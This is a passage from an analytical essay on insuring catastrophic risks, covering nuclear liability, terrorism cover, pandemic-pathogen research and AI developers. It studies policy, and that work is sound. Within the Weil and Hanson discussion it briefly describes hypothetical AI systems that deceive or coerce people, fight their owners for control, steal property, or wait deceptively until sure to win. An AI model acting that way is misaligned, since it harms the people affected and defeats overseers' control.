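Joy wanted the price of insurance to stop the most dangerous projects, but Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 largely so that nuclear reactors would be built. Private insurers did not know how likely a reactor accident was or how much harm it would do, and they were unwilling to cover a catastrophe. Utilities would not build reactors without protection from the claims. The Act therefore limited the industry's liability and set up a source of money for victims.

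Heal and Kunreuther (2010), in *Environment and Energy*, describe how the system divided the cost of an accident. Their amounts date from the mid-2000s and have risen since, but the structure is the same.

| Part of the loss | Who pays | Amount in the mid-2000s |
|---|---|---|
| The first claims | Private insurers, through a pool | $300 million for each site |
| Claims beyond the private cover | Every operator of a reactor in the country | Up to $100.59 million for each reactor, at $10 million a year |
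| Anything above the cap of about $10 billion | The Act does not name anyone | No fixed amount |

The law requires each utility to buy as much liability cover for a site as private insurers will sell, so the insurers determine how much cover is compulsory.

If the claims exceed that cover, every operator in the country has to contribute, wherever the accident happened. These contributions are called retrospective charges because they are due only after an accident. When there were 104 reactors, the charges could have raised up to about $10.5 billion. Operators would pay $10 million a year for each reactor, so raising the full amount would take ten years.

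The cap then protects the utilities from any further claims. Heal and Kunreuther estimated that $10 billion was perhaps a tenth of the likely cost of a meltdown that released radiation. They thought the federal government would almost certainly pay the rest, although the Act does not specify what the government owes.

A nuclear accident could cost much more near a large city. Heal and Kunreuther looked at Indian Point, a plant then operating 24 miles north of New York. Sandia National Laboratories had estimated in 1982 that a meltdown and release at one of the plant's reactors could kill 50,000 people quickly and another 14,000 through cancer. At $6 million a life, the deaths alone would come to $384 billion. Businesses might lose another $50 billion to $100 billion.

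By 2005, after almost fifty years, the system had paid only a little over $200 million in claims and legal costs. About $71 million of this was for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted. The insurers paid all of it, and no operator had ever had to pay a retrospective charge.

### Who gains from a safer reactor

These rules affect the incentive to be careful. Suppose, for example, that a plant has a one in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage to other people. Halving that chance would prevent $5 million a year in expected harm.

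The private insurers would save only $15,000 of that, because they would never pay more than $300 million, and $15,000 would pay for few visits from an engineer. An operator with one reactor would save about $5,000 a year in expected charges. It would owe the same charge for an accident at another operator's reactor as for one at its own. All the operators in the country combined would save about $520,000. The remaining $4.5 million or so would go to the victims or taxpayers who would otherwise bear the loss.

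The operator would also lose its reactor, which may well be its best reason to be careful. For a $4 billion plant, halving the risk would be worth another $200,000 a year to the operator, unless it had insured the plant as well. But the operator would have this reason even without a liability law.

These sums make it hard to believe that fear of a catastrophe drives the pool's inspections. The pool gains more by preventing smaller accidents, because it would have to pay their full cost. Working to prevent them may also make a catastrophe less likely, since a badly run plant is probably prone to both.

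The calculation also shows why the operators might watch each other. If one counts only the charges, together they have about a hundred times as much to gain from a safer reactor as its own operator does. Reddy, a blogger who has written about insurance for AI, claims that operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations partly because they realised someone else's negligence could cost them money. This is plausible, but he gives no source.

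### The pool and the mutual

American Nuclear Insurers, an insurance pool, has a monopoly on liability cover for American reactors, and its engineers inspect the plants. As Trout points out, the monopoly means that customers cannot leave for a rival if they dislike the pool's advice.

It is less certain that the pool rewards safe plants with lower premiums. Trout, relying on two doctoral theses about nuclear insurance, reports that the insurers use engineering models of how accidents happen to decide whom to cover and what to charge. Heal and Kunreuther complain that premiums do not reflect a plant's performance, and that a shutdown does not raise its premium.

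Both could be right if the models account for a reactor's design but not for how people run it. Trout's sources are also more recent, and the practice may have changed. The disagreement matters because the difference between a $185 premium and a $1,850 one seems to have made owners in Michigan replace their tanks. The retrospective charges certainly give no such reward, since the best-run reactor owes as much as the worst.

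Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' mutual insurer, mainly covers damage to its members' own plants, so it has a financial interest in preventing even accidents that hurt no one off site. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. The mutual has a motive to support this work because its members would have to pay for each other's mistakes.

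The mutual shows that insurance can support strict inspections, but it is weak evidence for compulsory liability insurance. The utilities own it and use it to insure their own property, so they might have wanted something like it even if the law had never made them insure against harm to their neighbours.

### Whether the nuclear insurers made reactors safer

Trout considers nuclear insurance a success. He points to the inspections, the accident models and the work of the institute, which he says commentators have found very effective. He thinks insurers add to the public regulator's work, but does not think they could replace it. His evidence shows that insurers did sensible things, but not how many accidents they prevented.

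The opposite reading is that Price-Anderson subsidises the industry and makes it less careful. Heal and Kunreuther take the subsidy seriously and mention Canada, which capped its utilities' liability in 1970. Canadian courts later had to consider whether the cap discouraged spending on safety. The economist Ralph Winter remarked that the utility Ontario Hydro was looking for alternatives to safety measures because the measures cost so much.

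Trout defends a cap by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what any firm pays. A cap set well above a firm's assets therefore removes no real incentive, and compulsory insurance up to the cap adds some. The argument is sound, but the American system doesn't fit it very well, because the $10 billion cap applied to the whole industry. A utility with one reactor and $5 billion in assets could have lost all $5 billion under ordinary liability, but under Price-Anderson it owed about $100 million after its insurance ran out, or 98 percent less.

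Critics of the insurers can also credit nuclear safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sets the safety standards and must license a reactor before a utility can run it. Trout himself lists the constant threat of government action among the reasons the industry's self-regulation worked.

Heal and Kunreuther also give the regulator little credit. They say there is a lot of evidence that the industry had captured it, meaning that it served the companies it was supposed to control. In their view, it inspected too little, partly because it had too few staff, and did not pursue bad management hard enough. They draw much of this from a 2006 report by David Lochbaum for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has often criticised the nuclear industry.

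No study appears to have isolated the effect of insurers on reactor safety, and doing so would be very hard. Every commercial reactor in the United States has operated under both Price-Anderson and a federal regulator, so there are no uninsured American reactors to compare them with. Michigan and Illinois could be compared because only one of them changed its insurance, while the same federal rules applied to both.

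The accident record provides little evidence about whether compulsory insurance made nuclear reactors safer. Heal and Kunreuther count two American reactors that had core meltdowns, Enrico Fermi in 1966 and Three Mile Island in 1979, and four others that closed for more than a year because of faults that could have led to one. Both meltdowns and most of the near misses happened in the 1960s and 1970s. Safety improved after that, but operators were gaining experience, the institute was starting its inspections, and the regulator was responding to Three Mile Island, all at about the same time.

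Meltdowns are also too rare to reveal even a large effect. If each of a hundred reactors has a one in 10,000 chance of a meltdown every year, there is a 74 percent chance that none of them will have one in thirty years. If insurers halve the risk, that chance rises to 86 percent. Thirty years without a meltdown are likely in both cases, so they would not show whether insurers had reduced the risk. Records of smaller faults would be more informative, but a researcher would still need some reactors with a different kind of insurance for comparison.

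Heal and Kunreuther wanted private insurers to take on a larger part of the nuclear risk and to offer lower premiums to plants that passed an inspection. They doubted that $300 million was the most private insurers could afford to cover, since they covered $10 billion or more against some other disasters. They also thought an insurer's inspectors would be harder to sway than inspectors who have only their fees at stake.

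A larger private share would give the pool more reason to inspect. In the example above, if the pool covered $10 billion instead of $300 million, halving the risk would save it $500,000 a year instead of $15,000. That would pay for many inspections, although it is still only a tenth of the benefit to everyone.

The insurers might not want to sell that much cover at a price the utilities would pay. Heal and Kunreuther cite a survey of 463 actuaries on what they would charge to insure against a defective product. When one in 1,000 was only the actuaries' best estimate of the chance of a loss, their median price was five times what it was when they were sure of that figure. If all the policies would also suffer losses at once, it was ten times as high. Heal and Kunreuther concluded that a nuclear disaster was probably uninsurable without government help, but that the cap and the flat charges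 were a poor way to provide it.

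## Losses too large for any insurer to pay

Some losses would be too large even for an insurer that priced carefully and resisted pressure from its customers. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A laboratory that released a similar virus could therefore owe more than a hundred times the cost of Katrina, and no insurer has that much money.

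The losses from a pandemic are correlated as well as large. If an accident has never happened, insurers have no record to base a price on, and a bad enough accident may leave no court to order payment. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) traces the usual tests of insurability to a list that Berliner drew up in 1982. That list is much like the conditions that Swiss Re applied to nanotechnology.

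### Terrorism cover after September 2001

Many insurers stopped selling terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001, even though the attacks did not bankrupt the industry. *Terrorism and Insurance Markets* (Gron and Sykes, 2003) reports that insurers immediately refused to sell airlines more than minimal cover for damage on the ground. Reinsurers, who faced most of the $40 billion or more in claims from the World Trade Center, announced that they would no longer cover terrorism. Insurers then said they would exclude it from commercial policies at renewal. Many property owners had promised their lenders to keep full insurance, so the exclusion threatened to put them in breach of their loan agreements.

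Airlines could not easily fly without cover, because their creditors and regulators expected them to have it. The government quickly began insuring them itself. An insurance mandate for dangerous technologies could lead to the same result. After an accident at one laboratory, insurers might stop covering all the others, however careful, and the government would have to close the whole field or insure it.

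Insurers sometimes refuse to sell cover when people want it most, even though they could charge more for it. Gron and Sykes explain this by the cost of capital. A large loss uses up an insurer's own money, and outside investors are slow to replace it because they can't tell whether the insurer wants to write profitable new policies or pay for its old mistakes. Until the insurer has rebuilt its capital from profits, it avoids risks that could strike many of its customers at once. Reinsurers withdrew from catastrophe cover in a similar way after Hurricane Andrew in the early 1990s.

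On this account, the shortage should be temporary, and part of it was. Just over six months after the attacks, insurers were ready to sell airlines some of the cover they had refused. Gron and Sykes therefore saw little need for the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed in November 2002. As they describe it, for three years the federal government would pay as much as 90 percent of losses above $10 billion, up to a total of $100 billion. If an attack cost $40 billion, the government could pay as much as $27 billion. It charged nothing for this promise, although some insurers had already sold policies expecting to bear part of the loss themselves.

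Gron and Sykes objected that the risk of an attack is a cost of building in a likely target, and that developers should bear it. They also doubted that the programme would be temporary, because insurers and property developers are well organised and taxpayers are not. They were right that it would last. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) cites a 2022 Treasury report on the programme's effectiveness, published almost twenty years after the programme began.

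Gron and Sykes expected the largest attacks, such as a nuclear bomb in a major city, to remain uninsurable. An insurer that covered such an event would have to charge far more than the expected loss, and customers would not pay that much to a company that might go bankrupt before paying them. Ordinary home policies already excluded acts of war and nuclear accidents. Many business policies also exclude losses from viruses, as some owners of closed shops and restaurants learned in 2020.

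War exclusions have caused little trouble for homeowners or their lenders. But if the law required firms to insure dangerous technologies, a similar exclusion for catastrophes would defeat the purpose, because a firm could comply with a policy that covered everything except the catastrophe. The law would have to forbid such exclusions, and insurers might then refuse to sell the policies.

### What a laboratory would pay

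In 2012 several research groups reported that they had made strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters said the research would help with vaccines and disease surveillance, while opponents feared a laboratory accident would start a pandemic. In 2014 the American government stopped funding new experiments of this kind and commissioned a study of the risks and benefits from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy.

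Gryphon could estimate the risk of an accident but not the benefits, because nobody knows in advance what research will find. To avoid having to estimate benefits, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016) proposed in *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* that someone independent estimate the expected damage from an experiment, and that the laboratory include that sum in the cost of its grant application. Scientists would judge the merit of each project as before, but a dangerous project would need more merit to justify its higher cost.

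Laboratories could pay for the risk their research poses to the public through an insurance premium. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie proposed strict liability for accidents, because after a catastrophe it may be impossible to prove that any one party was careless. The journal version of their proposal, *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (2017), gives the example of Pirbright, an English research site whose badly maintained drains led to an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2007. Prosecutors could not show negligence by a specific party, so the government, farmers and consumers bore the cost. Under the proposal, laboratories would also have to buy insurance, since many universities cover their own losses and could not pay for a pandemic.

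An insurer would need to estimate the chance of a pandemic and the likely number of deaths. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) showed how one might do this for a virulent flu virus that spreads easily.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worker catches the virus, per laboratory each year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that the infection then spreads around the world | 5% | 60% |
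| Share of the world's 7 billion people infected | 24% | 38% |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% |

Multiplying each column gives between about 1,700 and 1.9 million expected deaths for every year one laboratory does this work. Lipsitch and Inglesby published a slightly different range, 2,000 to 1.4 million. They also gave 2 million as the smallest death toll of such a pandemic, but multiplying their own figures gives about 17 million.

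The 0.2 percent comes from four recorded infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, but the chance of spread comes from models, and the death rate is close to a guess because nobody knows how deadly a new strain would be. Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons why the total might be too high, including better containment, vaccination of staff, and the possibility that a virus that spreads between ferrets would not spread between people. The total might also be too low, because other countries may have laxer laboratories and it counts only deaths.

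When Lipsitch presented the figures at a symposium in December 2014, Ron Fouchier, who led one of the H5N1 experiments, replied that he would rather have no numbers than ridiculous ones. Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*, disputed the assumptions behind the estimates. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, compares the range from Lipsitch and Inglesby with Fouchier's own figure of about one pandemic in 33 billion years.

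An insurer must estimate the probability of a disaster to set a premium. Suppose a pandemic would cost $10 trillion. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance of causing one at between 0.01 and 0.1 percent per laboratory each year. The premium would then be at least $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and no laboratory could afford to do the work. If Fouchier's figure is the yearly chance for one laboratory, the premium would be about $300 a year.

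The official study left the size of the risk uncertain. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Gryphon's work suggested a yearly chance of between 0.002 and 0.1 percent, a fiftyfold range, that an accident in this kind of research in the United States would cause a global pandemic. After the study, two members of the firm, Ritterson and Casagrande, called for more basic research on how laboratory accidents happen, in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017).

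Insurers could learn something from smaller accidents. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) counts more than fifty documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016, and mentions laboratory outbreaks of SARS in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. Such records can improve the first row of the table, but they are little help in predicting how an engineered flu would behave outside the lab.

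The same paper reports that fourteen laboratories were working on bird flu modified to spread between mammals as of 2017. Even a small risk at each laboratory adds up. If each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a pandemic, the chance of at least one pandemic in fifty years is about 50 percent. At 0.01 percent, it is about 7 percent.

Fourteen customers are also too few to make this cover a good business. Farquhar and colleagues thought building a model of the risk could cost an insurer more than it would ever earn from the cover. They suggested that governments subsidise the models and that the law cap the whole industry's liability at a level insurers could pay.

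Capping the payout lets insurers offer cover, but it also weakens the premium as an incentive to reduce risk. If the chance of an accident is one in 10,000 a year, a $50 billion cap lowers the annual premium for a $10 trillion pandemic from $1 billion to $5 million. A laboratory that halved the risk would still save $2.5 million a year, which could pay for a good deal of safety equipment. But the insurer would charge the same $5 million for a virus ten times as deadly, because its payout is capped either way. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues thought regulators would remain essential for the most extreme risks.

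Pielke's *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research* revived the proposal in a stricter form, which would allow risky pandemic research only if private insurers were able to cover it. This would give insurers the veto that Joy had in mind, but they might refuse coverage for reasons unrelated to danger, such as the small number of customers.

Alternatively, a public body could estimate the expected damage and charge the laboratory for it directly. This would not depend on insurers wanting the business, and it would also cover deliberate misuse, which Gryphon thought at least as serious as accidents. If a terrorist used a published paper to make a virus, a court might never establish which laboratory was responsible, but the laboratory would already have paid the charge. However, officials would lose no money if they set the charge too low, and laboratories would have a strong incentive to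 press for a low one. In 2016 the three researchers felt unable to choose between the two methods.

With either method, laboratories might hide accidents to keep their costs down. Farquhar and colleagues suggested forbidding insurers from raising a laboratory's premium after it reports an accident. That would keep higher premiums from discouraging reports, but it would also stop insurers from acting on some of their best evidence about which laboratories are careless.

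### Charging for smaller accidents

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. He wants courts to make firms pay for the risk of such disasters by adding punitive damages to the ordinary compensation for smaller accidents.

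Suppose a firm's technology has a one in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected cost is $10 million a year, but the firm will never pay most of it. Suppose the technology also causes a smaller accident about once every 100 years, which the firm can pay for. If a court awards $1 billion in punitive damages each time, the firm can expect to pay $10 million a year in punitive damages, the same as if it could be made to pay the whole $1 trillion.

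A $1 billion award is small enough for an insurer to cover. If mandatory insurance included punitive damages, premiums would therefore reflect the cost of the catastrophe without any insurer having to cover the catastrophe itself. Some American states bar insurers from paying punitive damages, so they would have to change their law first.

The method works only if the precautions that prevent the smaller accident also prevent the catastrophe. Suppose the firm can buy a filter for $1 million a year that halves the chance of the smaller accident but has no effect on the catastrophe. The firm buys it because it cuts expected punitive damages from $10 million to $5 million a year. A containment system that costs $3 million a year would halve both risks. Without the filter, the firm would have bought this system to save $5 million a year. With the filter in place, the system would save only $2.5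 million, so the firm doesn't buy it and the catastrophe remains as likely as before.

Weil has a formula that is supposed to prevent this. He sets it out in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum:

*S* = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub> / *C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub> / *E*<sub>A</sub>)

*S* is the punitive award to one victim, and *N* is the expected harm that nobody could collect, which is $10 million in the example. *C*<sub>P</sub> is the victim's own loss, and *C*<sub>T</sub> is the total payable harm that the firm should have expected to cause. *E*<sub>P</sub> measures how much the precautions that reduce the victim's expected loss also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected loss also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only 10 percent. *E*<sub>A</sub> is the average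 of *E*<sub>P</sub> over all the payable harm, so victims whose accidents are most like the catastrophe receive the largest awards.

Under this formula, the filter would save the firm nothing in punitive damages. Accidents would happen half as often, but each award would double to $2 billion because *N* would stay the same. The containment system would reduce *N* to $5 million and save the firm $5 million a year.

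But the jury now has to estimate *N*, which means telling a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe from a one-in-a-million chance. Insurers could not work out this probability. Weil hopes that AI researchers will supply it by testing whether a system can cause a particular kind of disaster and, if it can, how likely it is to do so. He imagines an AI that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces people into taking part. The patients who fell ill would sue, and the jury would ask how dangerous the system had looked when the company decided to release it.

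The awards also have to grow as payable accidents become rarer. If the smaller accident happened one year in 10,000, the award would have to be $100 billion, and most firms would again be unable to pay. A firm that prevented every payable accident would pay nothing, even if it had done nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Weil accepts that liability handles catastrophic risks badly when there is unlikely to be any warning first.

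Trout also objects that punitive damages for harm that has not happened would be a new use of them, and might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. He expects juries' estimates to vary widely, and thinks a firm facing such an unclear threat may find good lawyers a safer investment than safety measures. The last objection seems to me the most serious in practice, because in the example a lawyer who persuaded juries to halve *N* would save the firm as much as the containment system would.

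The economist Robin Hanson proposes a version that relies less on juries. In *Foom Liability*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he considers "foom", a scenario in which an AI improves itself so fast that its owners lose control of it and it kills everyone. He thinks this is less likely than some people do, but wanted a policy that would do little harm if he was right and help a great deal if he was wrong. He expects many near misses for every full disaster, because such a disaster would need many things to go wrong together. He would make AI owners strictly liable for near misses, require them to insure against that liability, and make them pay more the closer a miss came to disaster.

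The damages would be *D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*<sup>*N*</sup>. *H* is the harm to the victims, *N* is how many of eight conditions contributed to that harm, and lawmakers would choose *M* and *F*. Seven of the conditions concern the AI: it was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole property. The eighth is that its owners monitored it negligently.

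If *M* is $10 million, *F* is 2 and the victims lose $1 million, the owner owes $11 million when none of the conditions applies, $88 million when three do, and $2.8 billion when all eight do. A court can count conditions more easily than it can estimate a one in 100,000 risk. But the result depends heavily on numbers that lawmakers would have to pick with little to guide them. If *F* were 3 instead of 2, the award when all eight conditions apply would be $72 billion.

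The formula also rewards concealment. With *F* at 2, an owner who hid the evidence for one condition would halve the bill, and the owner would hold most of the evidence. An AI that was good at deception might also wait until it was sure to win, leaving no near miss to charge for. Even so, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who takes this danger far more seriously than Hanson does, said he could see the policy helping if governments enforced it worldwide. *foom liability*, a reply on LessWrong, at first took the policy for a near-total ban on advanced AI, but came to prefer it to a pause and suggested that the most ambitious laboratories carry $10 billion to $100 billion of cover.

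### Catastrophe bonds

Investors as a whole have far more money than insurers, and catastrophe bonds can make some of it available to cover disasters. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for AI. A developer would set up a separate company, which would sell bonds and keep the investors' money in safe assets. Each year the developer would pay the investors interest, much like a premium. If a defined catastrophe happened, the money would go towards the damage and the investors would lose it.

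The money from a catastrophe bond is set aside before any disaster, so victims don't have to worry that the insurer will go bankrupt. Farquhar and colleagues suggested these bonds for laboratories for this reason. American nuclear operators, by contrast, do not have to set aside their contributions before an accident.

However, the investors' money would cover only a small part of a $1 trillion loss. AI Frontiers guesses that investors would lose 2 percent of their money in an average year and would want an extra return of four to six times that because the risk is so uncertain. A developer would then pay 10 to 14 percent of its cover each year. If five large developers each paid about $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover in total, or at most 0.05 percent of the loss. AI Frontiers thinks the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years,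 which would still be at most 0.5 percent.

The bonds could do more for safety than for victims if the interest rate depended on how careful the developer was. Under the AI Frontiers proposal, an independent index of each developer's safety, based on audits and tests, would set part of the rate. On $100 million of bonds, a difference of four percentage points would be worth $4 million a year. The index would work like a credit rating, and it could fail in the same way if developers chose and paid the people who compiled it. Investors could be misled even with their own money at stake, as buyers of badly rated mortgage securities were before 2008.

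Someone must also define what counts as a catastrophe. If the bonds pay out only after a court ruling, victims may wait for years. The bonds could pay sooner if they were tied to a measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, but the payout might not match the harm people suffered. They could instead pay when losses across the industry passed a set total, but then careful developers would share the cost of accidents caused by careless ones.

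Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. A disaster caused by AI would probably bring down the shares of AI companies, so investors who held both those shares and AI disaster bonds would lose on both at once. AI Frontiers suggests that they could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. It also argues that a failure to sell the bonds would be informative, since it might mean that the danger was greater than developers had assumed. But the bonds might equally fail to sell because nobody knew how to price them.

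### Making rivals pay

Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed that if an AI developer caused more damage than it could pay for, the other leading developers should have to cover the rest. American states already do something similar when an insurer fails, through associations that make the surviving insurers pay its claims.

Suppose there are five developers, each able to pay $200 billion, and one of them has a one in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. If that developer alone were liable, it would expect to pay $2 million a year, so halving the risk would save it $1 million a year. Under Friedman's rule, the other four would also expect to pay $2 million each, so halving the risk would save them $4 million a year in total. Together, they would have more reason to make the dangerous developer careful than it would have itself. Friedman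 expects developers to share safety tools, agree on common standards and perhaps form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done.

Competitors are well placed to understand each other's technology, but they try to hide it from each other. They would need access to one another's laboratories, and Friedman suggests an exemption from competition law so that they could make safety agreements. They might also find it cheaper to help each other defeat lawsuits. Under ordinary liability, rivals have little reason to care whether a developer loses in court, but under this rule all of them would want the victims to lose. Friedman recognises that his proposal would have no effect if courts rarely hold developers liable.

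He would divide the bill among developers according to how risky each one is, and suggests estimating this from factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. These mostly measure how big a developer is, so a developer could reduce its share by shrinking but not by hiring better safety engineers, unless the formula also included its safety practices.

The scheme could create moral hazard, since a developer might take more risks if its rivals would pay for part of the damage. The simplest protection is to make the developer spend everything it has before its rivals pay anything. Friedman hesitates over this because a bankrupt developer might have been close to an important safety discovery, or might sell its technology to someone less careful. He suggests that the rivals' money could be a loan instead.

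A disaster that bankrupted one AI developer could also sharply reduce the value of the other four, so shares worth $200 billion before the accident might be worth much less when victims need the money.

### The state as last insurer

Governments tend to pay for disasters whether or not they have promised to. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress authorised about $25 billion in aid for New York, and a federal fund gave each victim's estate a six- or seven-figure sum. Gron and Sykes preferred such aid after the event to a formal promise beforehand, because they thought governments rarely price risks as a private insurer would. Trout argues instead that if a government cannot credibly refuse to help, it is already insuring the industry for free and may as well charge for the cover.

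*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes covering AI losses in layers, as the United States does for nuclear power. Private companies would bear the first losses, and the government would pay the rest. In return, the government could require better security, more disclosure or a contribution to the cost. Knowing the most they could lose should also keep private insurers from suddenly withdrawing coverage, as they did for terrorism. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that this kind of state support may let companies keep the profits while the public bears the losses, and that governments might compete to offer AI companies the easiest terms.

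Trout's scheme depends less on private insurers. Developers would have to pay the government a fee each time they trained an AI model above a certain size, and the fee would reflect the expected harm from disasters too large for any insurer to cover. Trout wants insurers to police developers for smaller catastrophes, but for these larger ones the government would charge developers directly. He also wants to avoid the crude pricing of the old nuclear fees, which were based on a plant's maximum power output and so gave its operator no reason to run it more safely.

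To set the fee, the government would regularly survey experts, including the developers. Each expert would estimate the risk and predict the others' answers. Under a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, experts would earn the most for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. In theory, they would earn the most by answering honestly if they expected most of the others to do so. Developers would still want to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee and making sure most of the experts are independent.

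This might get experts to say what they believe, but their beliefs could still be wrong. Lipsitch and Fouchier may both have been honest about bird flu. If a government took the ordinary average of a chance of one in 10,000 and a chance of one in 33 billion, the fee for a $10 trillion pandemic would be about $500 million a year. If it used the geometric mean, which gives less weight to the larger number, the fee would be about $550,000 a year.

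The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects that several of them supported. Under quadratic financing, the matching formula Trout recommends, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would get another $12 million from the government, while a project that received $4 million from one developer would get nothing extra. Developers would therefore gain by backing research useful to all of them.

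Trout admits that neither a government nor an insurer could pay for human extinction. But a fee collected before the disaster gives developers a reason to be careful even if nobody could ever pay a claim. Unlike Weil's damages, it can be charged before any smaller accident has happened. The government would still have to be willing to charge it. Congress provided terrorism cover for free in 2002 because property developers and insurers wanted it, and a government that hoped to lead the world in AI would be under similar pressure to keep the fee low.

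## Insurance and liability for frontier AI developers

At the end of 2026, frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, could buy very little insurance against a catastrophe. They held the usual corporate policies, such as general liability and cyber cover, but policies written specially for AI offered little cover. The reinsurer Munich Re offered up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest developers were willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it didn't exist.

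OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025 and was considering using some of its investors' money to pay claims, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic was already using its own money to help pay a $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused it of pirating their books. That settlement was thirty times Munich Re's limit, even though the claims were about copyright rather than a catastrophe.

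Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, as IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* reported. In the risk disclosures that such a sale requires, Anthropic warned that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review. It added that it might be unable to insure some AI liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, noted that the company also disclosed unlimited promises to cover other parties' losses and rising costs for directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance.

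The warning agrees with what insurers say about the market. It is not a forecast, though, because companies going public commonly list many risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

### Cover that insurers did not mean to sell

Insurers already cover a good deal of AI risk without having decided to. A law firm's professional liability policy, for example, may cover bad advice whether a lawyer or a chatbot wrote it. Insurers call this silent cover. Hindustan Times reports that the broker Aon estimates it makes up more than 90 percent of the AI risk insurers take on. Trout notes that courts tend to read an unclear policy in the customer's favour, so an insurer whose policy does not mention AI may well have to pay.

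Trout thinks silent cover probably pays for most of the small accidents that AI has caused so far. It would cover much less of the damage from a catastrophe, because existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure such as power grids. They also limit what the insurer pays for any single mistake.

Insurers have begun to remove the silent cover too. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Under the broadest one, a company's general liability policy doesn't cover injury or property damage arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed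 2,369 generative AI exclusions for such policies across 49 states. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, found that American regulators had approved more than 80 percent of the forms insurers submitted.

Insurers do not have to use the exclusions they file. S&P Global cited a report that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American had asked regulators to let them limit AI claims. But AIG told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts the standard forms automatically, and Bloomberg Law reports that the use of AI exclusions has been limited so far.

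The claims insurers have received do not explain their alarm. Allianz Commercial, a large business insurer, was tracking cases that could cost the industry about $100 million, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026). Some involved allegedly defective vehicle safety systems, and in others shareholders said executives had misled them about AI. Based on current claims, AI would not be among the twenty largest causes of loss for commercial insurers, though Allianz thinks the figures miss many AI losses that insurers record under other headings.

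Insurers have reason to fear correlated losses. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80 percent of the market for frontier models that businesses build into their own products, so a fault in one model could produce claims from thousands of businesses at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises insurers to exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying model and to cover mistakes in how a business uses it.

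Suppose an online shop's AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little human supervision, pays out $5 million in false refunds. Under such a policy, the insurer would pay if the shop had set the agent up badly. If the fault was in the model, the shop would bear the loss or recover it from the developer. The insurer would need detailed records of what the agent did to tell which was the cause.

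A blanket exclusion, like Continental Western's 2008 exclusion of nanotechnology, has the weakness of treating careful and careless customers alike. It avoids moral hazard, since customers must pay for their own mistakes, but it also gives insurers no reason to inspect those customers.

The special AI policies are closer to what supporters of insurance want. Insurers often set the terms after running simulations to see how frequently a model makes mistakes, which is a kind of audit. But some policies cover only a model the customer has declared in advance, and only for its declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems the customer cannot explain. That might rule out frontier models altogether, since Anthropic concedes that developers cannot fully control what their models do.

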